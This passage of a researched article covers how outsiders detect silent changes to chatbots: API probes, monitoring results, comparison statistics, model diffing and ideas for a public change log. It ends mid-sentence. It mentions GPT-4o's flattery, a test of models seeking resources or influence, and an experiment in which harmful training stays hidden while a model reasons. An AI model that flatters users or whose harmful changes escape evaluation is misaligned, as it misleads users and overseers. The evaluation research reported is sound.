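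| Repeated benchmark | Scores on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |

The accuracy figure is the chance that a test scores a comparison of the original with an altered copy higher than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect test would get 1.

Log probability tracking is only slightly more accurate than the benchmark, and their margins of error overlap widely, but it costs less than a thousandth as much. It also detects smaller changes. It reliably detected the deletion of about one weight in 1,000, while the benchmark did so only when about one in 16 was deleted, and model equality testing only when half were.

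Model equality testing probably did badly because most of the changes were so small. Gao and colleagues designed it to catch larger ones, such as a company compressing a model to save money. In their own trials, it detected compression and hidden watermarks a median of 77.4% of the time. Testers can also run it on any kind of task, including the one they care about, an advantage not reflected in the accuracy figures. A shift in the reply to "x" doesn't show whether the model has become worse at anything.

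Outsiders have to keep testing a chatbot to detect changes, so cost matters. A project called DailyBench ran a broad set of tests on five models four times a day, at $5 a day. It closed after 40 days because of the expense.

### When the API returns only text

Most APIs don't report log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues checked the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI companies. An endpoint is an address at which a company serves a particular model. Of the 710 endpoints that replied, only 164, or 23%, returned log probabilities.

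*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only the text of the reply. It relies on near-ties between the model's top two tokens, which also cause answers to vary at temperature zero. The tester sends many short random inputs, three times each, and keeps those that get more than one answer. For these inputs, the top two tokens are almost equally likely. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to make one clearly more likely, and the model then gives the same answer every time.

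The tester records 50 answers to each of five such inputs, and later checks the model by asking for only three more answers to each. If every tie is even, an unchanged model would give three identical answers to any one input a quarter of the time, but it would do so for all five inputs only about once in 1,000 checks.

The method reached an accuracy of 0.9 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model equality testing reached 0.61 for the same money. The researchers found suitable inputs for 78% of the 131 endpoints they tried. They left out models that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it is less clear how well the method would work on those. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the first token the model produced.

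### What the monitoring has found

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where nine companies served Meta's Llama models. Meta publishes the models' weights, so the researchers could run the originals themselves and compare the responses. Eleven endpoints gave measurably different responses. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. The paper discloses that one of its authors, Liang, co-founded Together AI. These results show that some hosts were serving something different from the original models, but not that any of them had changed it after launch.

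To look for changes over time, Chauvin and colleagues sent "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven providers of open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 | 34 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |

Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. Their rate was also higher, at about 1.1 changes per endpoint per year compared with 0.3 for the rest. Anyone can download an open-weight model and keep it unchanged, but a company hosting one can still compress the weights, replace its serving software or move to different chips.

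If OpenAI's endpoints had changed at the study's average rate, there would have been about six changes. Finding none supports the OpenAI employee's statement that the company doesn't alter models in the API after release. But the monitoring could detect only large changes. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if $S$ was far outside the endpoint's usual variation and above 1, which means the tokens' probabilities had typically shifted by a factor of about 2.7. A small shift, like the one Facchini suspects in GPT-4.1, could easily have gone unnoticed. The result also doesn't apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI updates under the same name.

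After noticing changes, the researchers asked some providers about them in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change, so the researchers could not tell how many of their alarms were correct.

Later projects have had a little more confirmation. Using the text-only method, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog, which recorded that on January 29, 2026, the company began sending requests for an old Mistral model to a different, larger one.

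*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring service that publishes its results on a public website. Every few hours, the service sends an endpoint 800 short requests and compares the responses with an earlier set. An hourly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would raise about 438 false alarms a year for a model that never changed, so the service adds up the evidence from successive checks before it declares a change. In trials, it detected a new model version or a compressed model at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a cut in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

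In December 2025, the service reported a change at a hosting company called Parasail. The company confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.

### What an alarm leaves open

The Parasail alarm was correct, although nobody had updated the model. Such tests react to new weights, an edited prompt, different software or a replaced chip. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Ventor-QTest* that text alone cannot prove which part of a system changed or whether the change was intentional.

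In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how easily the causes get mixed up. Their test repeatedly asks a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colors. Models choose some options more often than others even when told to choose at random, and these preferences differ between models. With 250 requests, the test could usually tell any two of 16 recent models apart. Those requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced.

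They then kept the model the same and changed its settings. The minor changes included adding a neutral system prompt and shortening the maximum reply. Some of these often set off the alarm for GPT-6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek Flash. The alarm went off less often for Claude Sonnet 5.5, in at most 31% of tests for any minor change. A test this sensitive can help outsiders notice an edited system prompt, but someone who sees only the alarm could easily mistake the edit for a new model.

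If a company has replaced the whole model, outsiders can sometimes identify the new one. In simulations, Miao and colleagues identified the replacement correctly 99.9% of the time from ten answers to each of five questions. This works only if the tester has already recorded the replacement model's usual answers, so it would not identify a new, unreleased version.

Some endpoints are so unstable that an alarm is only weak evidence of a change. In November 2025, nearly every check of the model Kimi K2 at the host DeepInfra raised an alarm, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, was completely stable. Leshin and colleagues note that it can be hard to tell a change from constant instability.

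A monitor that detects no change is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to three unofficial resellers of well-known models and reports that one reseller's "GPT-5" differed from the real one. But the paper warns against treating a pass as proof that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the questions in the sample.

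A fault that affects only some requests is also easy to miss. At its worst, the August 2025 problem with Claude affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. A batch of ten requests would have produced one or two bad responses on average, and none about 17% of the time. Wu and colleagues therefore report the worst results from repeated long tests as well as an average.

A company that wanted to hide a change could recognize the test questions, especially the single letter "x", and send them to the old model. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught doing this would harm a company more than an undisclosed update would. A company can also make testing harder without meaning to. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter. This made the one-token test impossible there, though it still worked on OpenAI's own API.

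### Testing the chat app

All of these methods use the API, which can behave differently from the app. Testing an app is much slower. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, built a tool that types questions into the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites and collects the answers. They used 11 paid accounts and limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid triggering the sites' bot defenses.

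At that pace, running all 28,659 questions in the six standard ability tests that Wang and colleagues started with would take about 24 days. They used a shortened version with 858 questions, which would take about 17 hours. The chatbot could be updated during either run. They could not turn off web search in Gemini, so they added an instruction not to use it. They also could not find out exactly which model was answering, so even a clear change in the results might have come from the router sending questions to a different model.

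Their tool is open source and can keep monitoring the apps, so outsiders could use it to track a small set of important questions. Fifty questions asked three times each would fit within one three-hour limit. Outsiders would then notice if a chatbot began to name a different chancellor, but they would not find a subtle change in one answer out of thousands.

### Terms that restrict testing

Testing can also conflict with a company's terms of service. Of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined, six restrict benchmarking or may do so. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes", although Cohere had one of the highest scores for disclosure. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have broader clauses about competing products, which they could plausibly apply to benchmarking. Together AI also bans benchmarking.

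In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so this doesn't show that Anthropic would treat university researchers the same way. Still, the clause's wording gives researchers little assurance, and losing access would leave a permanent gap in a long-running record. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company.

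### Tests by business customers

Businesses that build products on these models have their own reasons to test them. A program that reads a model's output can stop working if the format changes, as the format of GPT-4's code did in 2023. Software engineers guard against this with regression tests, which check that what used to work still does.

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) suggest how a business can check a new version of a language model before adopting it. The business first writes down what its product needs, for example that at least 95% of the database code must pass its tests and that every data file must have valid formatting. It then tests the new version against each requirement separately, so that an improvement in one can't hide a failure in another, and doesn't adopt the version if it falls short.

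In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, the database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, but structured data files varied much more. One database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues take this as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

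Regression tests also leave open how many runs are enough and how strict the limits should be. Engineers will waste time on false alarms if the limits are too strict and miss real failures if they are too loose. The tests work best when a business can test both the old and new snapshots before deciding whether to switch. They can't hold back a silent update, because customers are already using the changed system by the time a test fails.

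## Can answers be compared version by version, as Wikipedia pages are?

A business can use regression tests to check whether a new model is good enough for its own product. A public history would have to show everyone what had changed, and the obvious template is the edit history that Wikipedia keeps for each article.

### What carries over from Wikipedia

When someone saves an edit to a Wikipedia article, the site stores the new text as a revision, with the time, the name of the account and usually a short summary of the edit. Each revision has a permanent link, and readers can see a diff of any two, even ones made years apart. An editor can undo a bad change by restoring an older revision. Administrators can hide a revision that contains, for example, somebody's home address, but its entry stays in the page history.

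Wikipedia's revision history depends on each article being one text that all readers see. A chatbot writes a new answer to every request, so it has no page to save. The closest equivalent to a page is a question asked under stated settings, with the full range of answers the chatbot gives, and how often it gives each, serving as the page's text.

A word-by-word diff of two answers would mostly show noise. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, ran 2,000 chat prompts twice through two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They turned off random sampling and changed only the batch size between runs. The wording still differed in 82.8% of Qwen's answers and 32.0% of Llama's.

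An answer has no author either. OpenAI's staff chose the reward signals that made GPT-4o flattering in April 2025, but nobody wrote the flattering replies. A history could record who approved a change to the system and why, roughly as a Wikipedia edit summary does, but it could not attribute a particular sentence to anyone.

Permanent links and restoration work only partly for chatbots. A link to a saved answer shows what a chatbot wrote on one occasion. A link to a snapshot is more useful because a reader can ask the question again, but it stops working when the company retires the snapshot. Only the company can put old weights back into service, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish a true replay of old answers from settings such as a temperature of zero or a fixed seed (a number that determines the random choices). These settings can reduce variation within one snapshot,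 but they don't guarantee that the snapshot will remain available.

Wikipedia's practice of hiding the text of some revisions would also work well for chatbot answers. Some saved answers will contain personal details or dangerous instructions, and whoever keeps the history could withhold their text and still report that the answer had changed.

On Wikipedia, a single diff shows both what an editor did and what readers now see. For a chatbot, a record of what the developer changed doesn't show how the answers changed, and the link between the two is often unknown. A full history would therefore need a configuration record of what parts the system has and when each changed, a statistical record of the answers before and after, and an explanation of why the answers changed. A company could already keep an exact configuration record, and anyone with API access could already compare answers, within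 limits. Explanations are feasible for simple edits, but rarely for a newly trained model.

### An exact record of the configuration

Ordinary software can store every version of the system prompt, the list of tools and the default settings, and show exactly what changed between versions. For the weights, the record could contain a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. Changing even one weight would almost certainly change the hash. A company could also use a hash to record that it had changed a safety filter without publishing the filter.

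Open models already have public revision histories. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (2024) examines the changes that developers recorded for models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. Each change has an identifier, a title and a list of the files it affected. One entry for a compressed version of the Chinese model ChatGLM2-6B is titled "Update quantized gemm kernel" and lists one file, quantization.py. A programmer can open that file and see what changed, but most users would not understand the title, and neither the title nor the file shows whether the model's answers changed.

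A Wikipedia article has only one current revision, but a company may run several configurations of its chatbot at once, because it releases changes in stages and tests alternatives on different groups of users. A chatbot's revision history would therefore also have to list which users got which configuration. If the app showed a configuration number beside each answer, a user who got a strange reply could look up the right entry.

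### Choosing the questions

To compare answers, someone has to ask each version the same fixed set of questions, called the question panel. The result depends heavily on which questions they choose. If a company limits the panel to the subject of the update, most of the effects could go unnoticed.

Usama and Qadir trained Qwen on 2,000 medical exam questions, then compared its multiple-choice answers in eleven areas with those of the original model. Its choice changed on 22.1% of the medical questions and 9.9% of the others. Because most of the test questions were not medical, only about a third of the changed answers were about medicine. Accuracy on the other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, so the overall score did not show that 7.7% of those answers had switched between right and wrong. The same training changed about 7% of the non-medical answers in a version of Qwen ten times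 the size. Large companies train their models on far more varied material, so the figures for ChatGPT or Claude could be quite different.

The panel should also include questions on which the model has no strong preference between answers. When Qwen or Llama was almost evenly split between two options, training on another subject changed its choice 50% to 60% of the time. When it strongly preferred one option, its choice changed at most 0.4% of the time. A panel made up of questions with one strongly preferred answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", would look stable through nearly any update.

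Popular search queries, like those used in the test of chatbots' election answers, are a good source of questions for the panel because they are close to what people ask. For questions of judgment, Anthropic has released more than 300,000 queries that bring a model's principles into conflict, such as helpfulness and staying within safety bounds. Leading models from four companies showed distinct patterns in their responses to these queries. Whoever keeps the panel could draw a few hundred of them at random.

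Usama and Qadir propose that, before training, the company also describe which answers it means to change and publish a hash of the description, so that it can't alter the description later. An auditor then compares the old and new models on questions the description doesn't cover. If none of the first 451 answers changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that the update affected fewer than 2% of such answers. Ordinary training mostly failed even a 5% limit, but most models passed it after Usama and Qadir added a penalty for departing from the old model's answers on other questions.

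Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a slow change. After four ordinary updates in a row, 19.0% of Qwen's answers and 41.1% of Llama's differed from the original model's on subjects that none of the updates was supposed to affect. Wikipedia lets readers compare any two revisions. This would be just as useful for chatbots, and it is easy to provide if whoever keeps the history saves all the answers.

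### From saved answers to a fair comparison

A single wording is a weak test, since a model may respond to an incidental word. Kaplan therefore uses six paraphrases of each question. But answers to paraphrases tend to be correlated, so they don't count as six independent pieces of evidence. In Kaplan's tests, this tripled the variance of some comparisons, so 180 answers carried about as much information as 60 independent ones. Facchini's study of startup investments had the same problem with its 36 founder names. Adding questions therefore provides more information than adding paraphrases.

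Next, the keeper has to group the answers by meaning. "Friedrich Merz", "Merz, of the CDU" and "It's Chancellor Merz" belong together, while "Olaf Scholz" and a refusal are separate groups. The keeper should ideally fix the groups before looking at the new answers. For longer replies, another language model usually does the sorting. Kaplan had one sort 600 replies twice, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The keeper must use the same version of that model for the old and new answers, because otherwise an update to the sorter could look like a change in the chatbot. If the keeper saves every reply in full, a better model can sort them again later.

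Even after grouping by meaning, an unchanged model will disagree with itself. Usama and Qadir measured this for several kinds of answer by changing only the batch size. The right-hand column shows what happened when they trained the models on medical questions or on a rule for filing news stories, and then asked about other subjects:

| What they compared | Answers that changed, same model | Answers that changed after training |
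|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice answers | 0.7–0.9% | 8.4–32.6% |
| Short factual answers, by meaning | 4.6–5.2% | 31–61% |
| Final answers to math problems | 4.0–6.8% | 8.0–16.1% |
| Open-ended chat, by meaning | 11.4–21.4% | 42.2–51.3% |
| Open-ended chat, exact wording | 32.0–82.8% | 97.6–99.8% |

The middle column is a null test, in which only the batch size changes. The meaning of 42.2% of Qwen's chat answers changed after the medical training, but 21.4% also changed in the null test, so the training can't be blamed for all of the changes. Short questions with definite answers are much easier to compare. The figures for meaning depend on another language model's judgment, which Usama and Qadir did not check against people's.

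The chatbot's settings also have to stay the same each time the panel is run. Memory should be off, or the account should be new. The panel should be run once with search off, so that the answers reflect the model and its instructions, and once with search on, which is closer to what users see. For the second run, the keeper must also save the pages the chatbot found. The entry should include the thinking time, language, country and subscription plan.

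If both versions are still available, the fairest way to compare them is to question them alternately on the same day. Kaplan found that an unchanged model's score could vary by up to about 3 points between servers, enough to be mistaken for a small update.

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose a chatbot names Scholz as chancellor in 18 of 20 answers before an update and in 12 of 20 afterward. That looks like a clear change, but it falls just short of the usual standard of evidence. Ten of the 40 answers named someone else, two before the update and eight after. If the update had no effect, those ten should be distributed at random between the two batches. Fisher's exact test adds up the chances of every split at least as uneven as 2 and 8, in either direction:

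$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{20}{0}\binom{20}{10} + \binom{20}{1}\binom{20}{9} + \binom{20}{2}\binom{20}{8}}{\binom{40}{10}} \approx 0.065$$

Even if the chatbot had not changed, a gap this large would appear in about one in 15 comparisons with these totals. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is one in 20, or 0.05.

The more questions a panel contains, the more false alarms it is likely to produce. If none of the answers to 1,000 questions has really changed, testing each at the 5% level can produce up to about 50 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of questions, which lowers the threshold for each to p = 0.00005. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, but it requires much more evidence of a change. With 20 answers per version, if the old version gave the same reply every time, the test would flag a change only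 if the new version gave that reply 8 times or fewer.

With 100 answers per version, the same fall from 90% to 60% gives a p-value below 0.00001, which easily passes the test. The test would still miss smaller changes. For an answer the chatbot gives about half the time, it would reliably detect only a shift of roughly 35 percentage points or more.

The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the listed changes, rather than trying to prevent every one. For example, if 40 of the 1,000 questions have p-values of 0.002 or less, the keeper can list all 40 and expect no more than about two to be false. This standard is reasonable for a public list that others will check. A newspaper reporting on one changed answer should want stronger evidence.

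Comparing two versions on 1,000 questions, with 100 answers per question from each version, requires 200,000 answers. If a question takes 50 tokens and an answer 200, the comparison uses 10 million input tokens and 40 million output tokens. Prices differ widely between models, but at an assumed $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, this would cost $420. If the model also spends 2,000 tokens on reasoning before each answer, the cost rises by $4,000.

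Testing in two rounds requires fewer answers. The keeper first asks each version every question 20 times, for 40,000 answers, and keeps the questions with a p-value below 0.10. If 150 questions remain, asking each version those questions 100 more times adds 30,000 answers, bringing the total to about a third of the original 200,000. The second test must use only the new answers, because the first ones were used to choose the questions.

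This saving is possible only while both versions are available, and a chat app seldom offers both. At Wang and colleagues' pace of 150 questions every three hours, collecting 100,000 answers from one version of an app would take 83 days, and by then the chatbot would probably have changed again. A panel of 50 questions with 20 answers each would take 20 hours. A public record of the apps would therefore have to be much smaller than one based on APIs.

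### How reasoning can hide a change

Testing a method on changes of known size makes it easier to calculate the smallest change it can detect. Kaplan did this in October 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B and with Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers. Kaplan trained copies of both on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The main test used 30 questions, each in six wordings, to measure how often each model turned down chances to gain more resources or influence than its task required.

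For the null test, Kaplan put every question to each model twice. The two sets of results typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of 40 comparisons, the difference was large enough to look like a real change, which is what chance would produce. The smallest change a test will detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much the result varies by chance. This came to about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on. For Llama, and for Qwen with reasoning off, it was between 6.5 and 11 points, because their answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. A better grader would help much less, since grading errors caused only 2% to 16% of the variation.

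Kaplan also found that training on harmful advice could change a model in ways that didn't appear in its answers as long as it reasoned first. The table shows how many percentage points less often Qwen gave the desired answer than a copy trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of the training advice | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | 4.7 |
| 50% | 0.9 | 15.0 |
| 75% | 1.2 | 30.4 |
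| 90% | 8.7 | 36.1 |
| 100% | 12.1 | 42.9 |

At 75%, a test with reasoning on would have found no change, although the same weights gave far worse answers with reasoning off. On ordinary medical questions, 2% of that model's answers were harmful with reasoning on, compared with 42% with it off. Most of the difference disappeared after only 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit often cut the model off before it had finished. One of several possible explanations Kaplan offers is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason.

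A revision history could therefore give the wrong date for a change. Suppose a company retrains its model in March and the panel, run with reasoning on, shows no change. In June the company cuts the default thinking time, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, and the answers get worse. The history would link the worse answers to the June setting, even though the March training was part of the cause. Running the panel at the shortest and longest thinking times after every update would help avoid this mistake. Kaplan tested only two small models and made the changes deliberately, so it is unknown whether reasoning hides as much in the models behind popular chatbots.

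How a history words its negative findings also matters. Kaplan could say that the 75% model was within 3 points of the comparison copy with reasoning on, which is much more informative than "no change". A history should also list results by subject, because a single overall score would be misleading. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, well within the margin of error, while the score for self-interest fell by about 18.

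### Finding changes that nobody thought to test

A fixed panel of questions can detect changes only in the answers to those questions. Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues (2024) noted in *Model ChangeLists* that companies selling machine learning through APIs documented performance changes poorly, even though an update could affect the systems that customers had built on those APIs. Newer tools use language models to find the differences between versions and describe them in words.

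*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for comparing two models that needs only the text of their answers. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. A third model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the third model summarizes each group in a sentence. A language model then checks each sentence against 500 new prompts, recording how often the described behavior appears and how often the sentence correctly predicts which model shows it.

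They applied this to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a stable release and a later preview, and found differences that Google had not documented. A manual count confirmed that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with formatted equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. "Uses tables much more often", with the two table percentages, would be a better changelog entry than most of OpenAI's.

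The interpretability team at Google DeepMind built an agent that writes its own prompts. The agent questions two models, guesses how they differ and tests the guess, for up to ten rounds. The team instructed it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence that they aren't, and ran it 50 times for each pair of models. Some of the findings are relevant to safety. For example, when asked for help with serious violence or weapons, Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline number to its refusal, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only when the user mentioned self-harm. Among the odder findings, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne".

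The team also tested the agent on pairs of identical models, and it rarely reported a difference. In another test, they secretly told one model to answer in French when given prompts of fewer than 30 words. The agent concluded that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters, which is very close to 30 words. It was generally better at finding what had changed than at finding when the change applied.

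Both methods missed a difference that researchers had deliberately created by training a version of Google's open model Gemma to assume that the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues' method detected that this version's answers were shorter and less detailed, but not the assumption, which never came up explicitly in the answers to their prompts. The DeepMind agent didn't find it either, even though it could write any prompt. These tools can therefore add to a revision history but can't show that it is complete.

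The simpler method has a practical advantage for silent updates because it works on saved answers. Someone who had stored replies to 1,000 varied prompts could run it after the old version was gone. The agent has to query both versions, so it can only compare models that are still available.

### Explaining why the answers changed

If a company changes only one line of a prompt, comparing answers with and without that line is enough to test whether it caused a change in the answers. The same test works for any part the company can switch back separately, including a filter, a tool or a setting. Changes caused by new weights are much harder to explain, because training changes the weights all together.

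A model can learn something its training was not meant to teach, even when the purpose of the training is clear. In one of their experiments, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen to file science and technology news under Business. It learned to do so, but it also changed 21.8% of its answers on unrelated subjects. Business was always option C in the training questions, and more than 80% of the unrelated answers that changed had moved to C, because the model had partly learned to prefer that letter. The researchers confirmed this by retraining it with the options in random order, which reduced the unrelated changes to 7.9%. A company summarizing the original update would probably have said only that it improved the sorting of news.

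Researchers can use several tools to look inside a model for the cause of a change in its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject, and found that the differences on the first few tokens of random text were enough to indicate the subject. A method published in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal about the inner workings of language models, separates the effects of new training data from those of changes to the model. It requires both versions of the weights and their training data, which normally only the company has.

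Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) developed a way to compare models with different designs. They train a program to break both models' internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that often correspond to a concept. They reserve part of the program for features found in only one model. To test what a feature does, they make it stronger or weaker and see how the answers change. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, they found a feature associated with the views of the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, the model discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refused to do.

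They found that feature in all five of their attempts, so the result is fairly robust. But a single comparison can produce thousands of features, only a few of which may matter, and the method doesn't show whether a developer created a behavior on purpose. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) suggests that such a tool might have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before release. That is plausible but untested, because the researchers had used the tool only on small open models and not yet on successive versions of a leading company's model.

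Kaplan's results are a reason for caution about such internal evidence. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted an internal measure of power-seeking, and harmful advice added a further shift about half as large. Yet the model trained on correct advice behaved no worse. A large internal change is evidence that training had an effect, but not that users will notice it or that it is harmful.

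### What an entry might look like

The entry below is invented. It covers a simple case, in which a company corrects the name of the German chancellor by editing its chatbot's system prompt:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Date | June 10, 2025, 09:00 UTC; all users by June 12 |
| Product | Chat app, all plans; API not affected |
| What changed | System prompt, one line added: "Friedrich Merz became chancellor of Germany on May 6, 2025." |
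| What stayed the same | Weights (same hash), filters, router, tools and thinking time |
| Reason and approval | Users reported outdated answers; approved by the head of the prompt team |
| Test | 1,000 questions in 5 wordings, 20 answers to each wording; search and memory off; old and new prompts tested in alternation on June 9 |
| Null test | Old prompt compared with itself: no questions flagged |
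| Intended change | "Who is the chancellor of Germany?" Merz: 10 → 99 answers in 100; Scholz: 90 → 1 |
| Side effect | "Who was chancellor of Germany in 2023?" Scholz: 100 → 62 answers in 100; Merz: 0 → 38 |
| Other 998 questions | None flagged; a shift of less than about 35 points in a single answer could have gone unnoticed |
| Cause | The added line, the only difference between the two systems tested |

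The line about the side effect is the most useful one for readers because it shows that the correction introduced a new error about the past. A changelog entry that said only "more reliable facts" would have hidden that error. The company could also have found the error on June 9, the day before release, and reworded the correction to say that Scholz had been chancellor until then.

If the company had released new weights instead, the entry would have shown two different hashes, probably a longer list of changed answers, and often "unknown" as the cause.

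## Who could keep the record, and how could it be trusted?

Most of the details in an entry like the one about the German chancellor can come only from the company that runs the chatbot, which also has the most to lose from an embarrassing entry. Outsiders have less to hide, but they see much less. There are four main options:

| Keeper | What it can see | Who pays | What it could conceal or miss |
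|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | Every part of the system, with dates and reasons | The provider | It could leave out an entry or reword it later |
| An archive or university | Published documents, and answers from the API or app | Grants, donations, volunteers or subscribers | It misses causes, small changes and anything between tests |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Taxpayers, or fees on companies | It could keep findings secret, and may rely on companies' own reports |
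| The provider logs changes and outsiders test answers | Causes from the log, effects from the tests | Each side pays for its part | Both could miss a change that the provider omits and the tests are too weak to detect |

### Companies that edit their old entries

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish dated lists of the models they retire, and both have rewritten old entries. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the entry announcing the end of Claude 1 is dated September 4, 2024, but the recommended replacement has the date October 1, 2025, in its name, so Anthropic must have changed the entry later. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a version of OpenAI's list that gave GPT-5.5 as the replacement for GPT-5. By November 18, 2026, the same entry listed GPT-6.1 Sol instead, still under its original notice date of June 11.

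These edits help developers, who need to know which model to move to now. But anyone using the lists as history would get the companies' past advice wrong, and would need an old copy to notice the mistake. A company would have a much stronger motive to reword an entry about a harmful update.

### Archives run by outsiders

Several groups already save copies of AI companies' documents. One collection at Open Terms Archive has checked 56 policy documents from 12 AI services twice a day since November 11, 2025, and a lab at the University of Bremen uses the data in a long-term archive. A law school clinic at Sciences Po in France started an older collection, which covered 48 services, in 2023 and later handed it to volunteers. According to Open Terms Archive, tracking for that collection ended on December 1, 2025.

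ConductAtlas stores each version of a page with its hash and charges $19 a month for alerts. But automatic comparison also flags trivial changes. For example, ConductAtlas flagged a change to an OpenAI page that was only a new item in the list of related articles.

Archives of documents can sometimes reveal a change in a model. A watchdog group called the Midas Project tracks companies' safety policies on a public site, Watchtower. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that in February 2026 the group looked into Google's updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. Deep Think had scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. A Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing safety tests applied. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher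 infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but only Google could say for certain. Deep Think also spends longer on each problem, which could account for part of the difference in scores.

Archiving answers costs more than archiving documents, but not a great deal. DailyBench closed after 40 days because of its cost, though a full year at $5 a day would have cost only $1,825. At GPT-4.1's prices, using the one-letter test to check all 189 endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored every hour would cost about $26 a year, but it wouldn't show which answers had changed. At the prices assumed earlier for the 1,000-question panel, a monthly run through one API would cost about $210, or $2,210 if the model reasons before each answer.

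A university could afford any of these. The bigger expense is probably staff, since somebody has to investigate alarms and repair the software whenever a company changes its API. DailyBench and the volunteers' archive both stopped, which suggests that a long record needs an institution with a duty to continue it.

### A regulator, or a shared record

A regulator could demand things that outsiders can't get, including the text of secret filters, but it would still need a way to check what companies told it. Gallagher points to financial auditing, in which a nonprofit board writes American accounting standards and a federal agency oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for meeting them. These bodies could inspect companies' configuration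 records. But if the companies paid them directly, as they pay financial auditors, the bodies would have a reason to keep their clients happy.

Governments also run chatbots. A federal regulator would be a poor choice as the only keeper of the record for America.gov, because the change there that most needed explaining concerned the president's own claims.

Combining a company's log with outside tests avoids some of these problems. When a test suggests a change, outsiders can look for a matching entry in the log, as Chauvin and colleagues did with Together AI's changelog. If there is no entry, they can ask the company about a specific date. Large customers could keep records too. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes that hospitals record the model version, instructions and configuration every time they use an AI system. A hospital would have to rely on the provider for the version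 name, but its records would show which patients an undisclosed change might have affected.

This looks like the most workable of the four arrangements because neither side has to be fully trustworthy or see everything. It still depends on the company not rewriting its log.

### How to make a log hard to rewrite

Anyone who has saved a file's hash can use it like a fingerprint, to check that the file hasn't changed. A log can use a structure called a Merkle tree to combine the hashes of all its entries into one, called the root. With four entries, the root $R$ is

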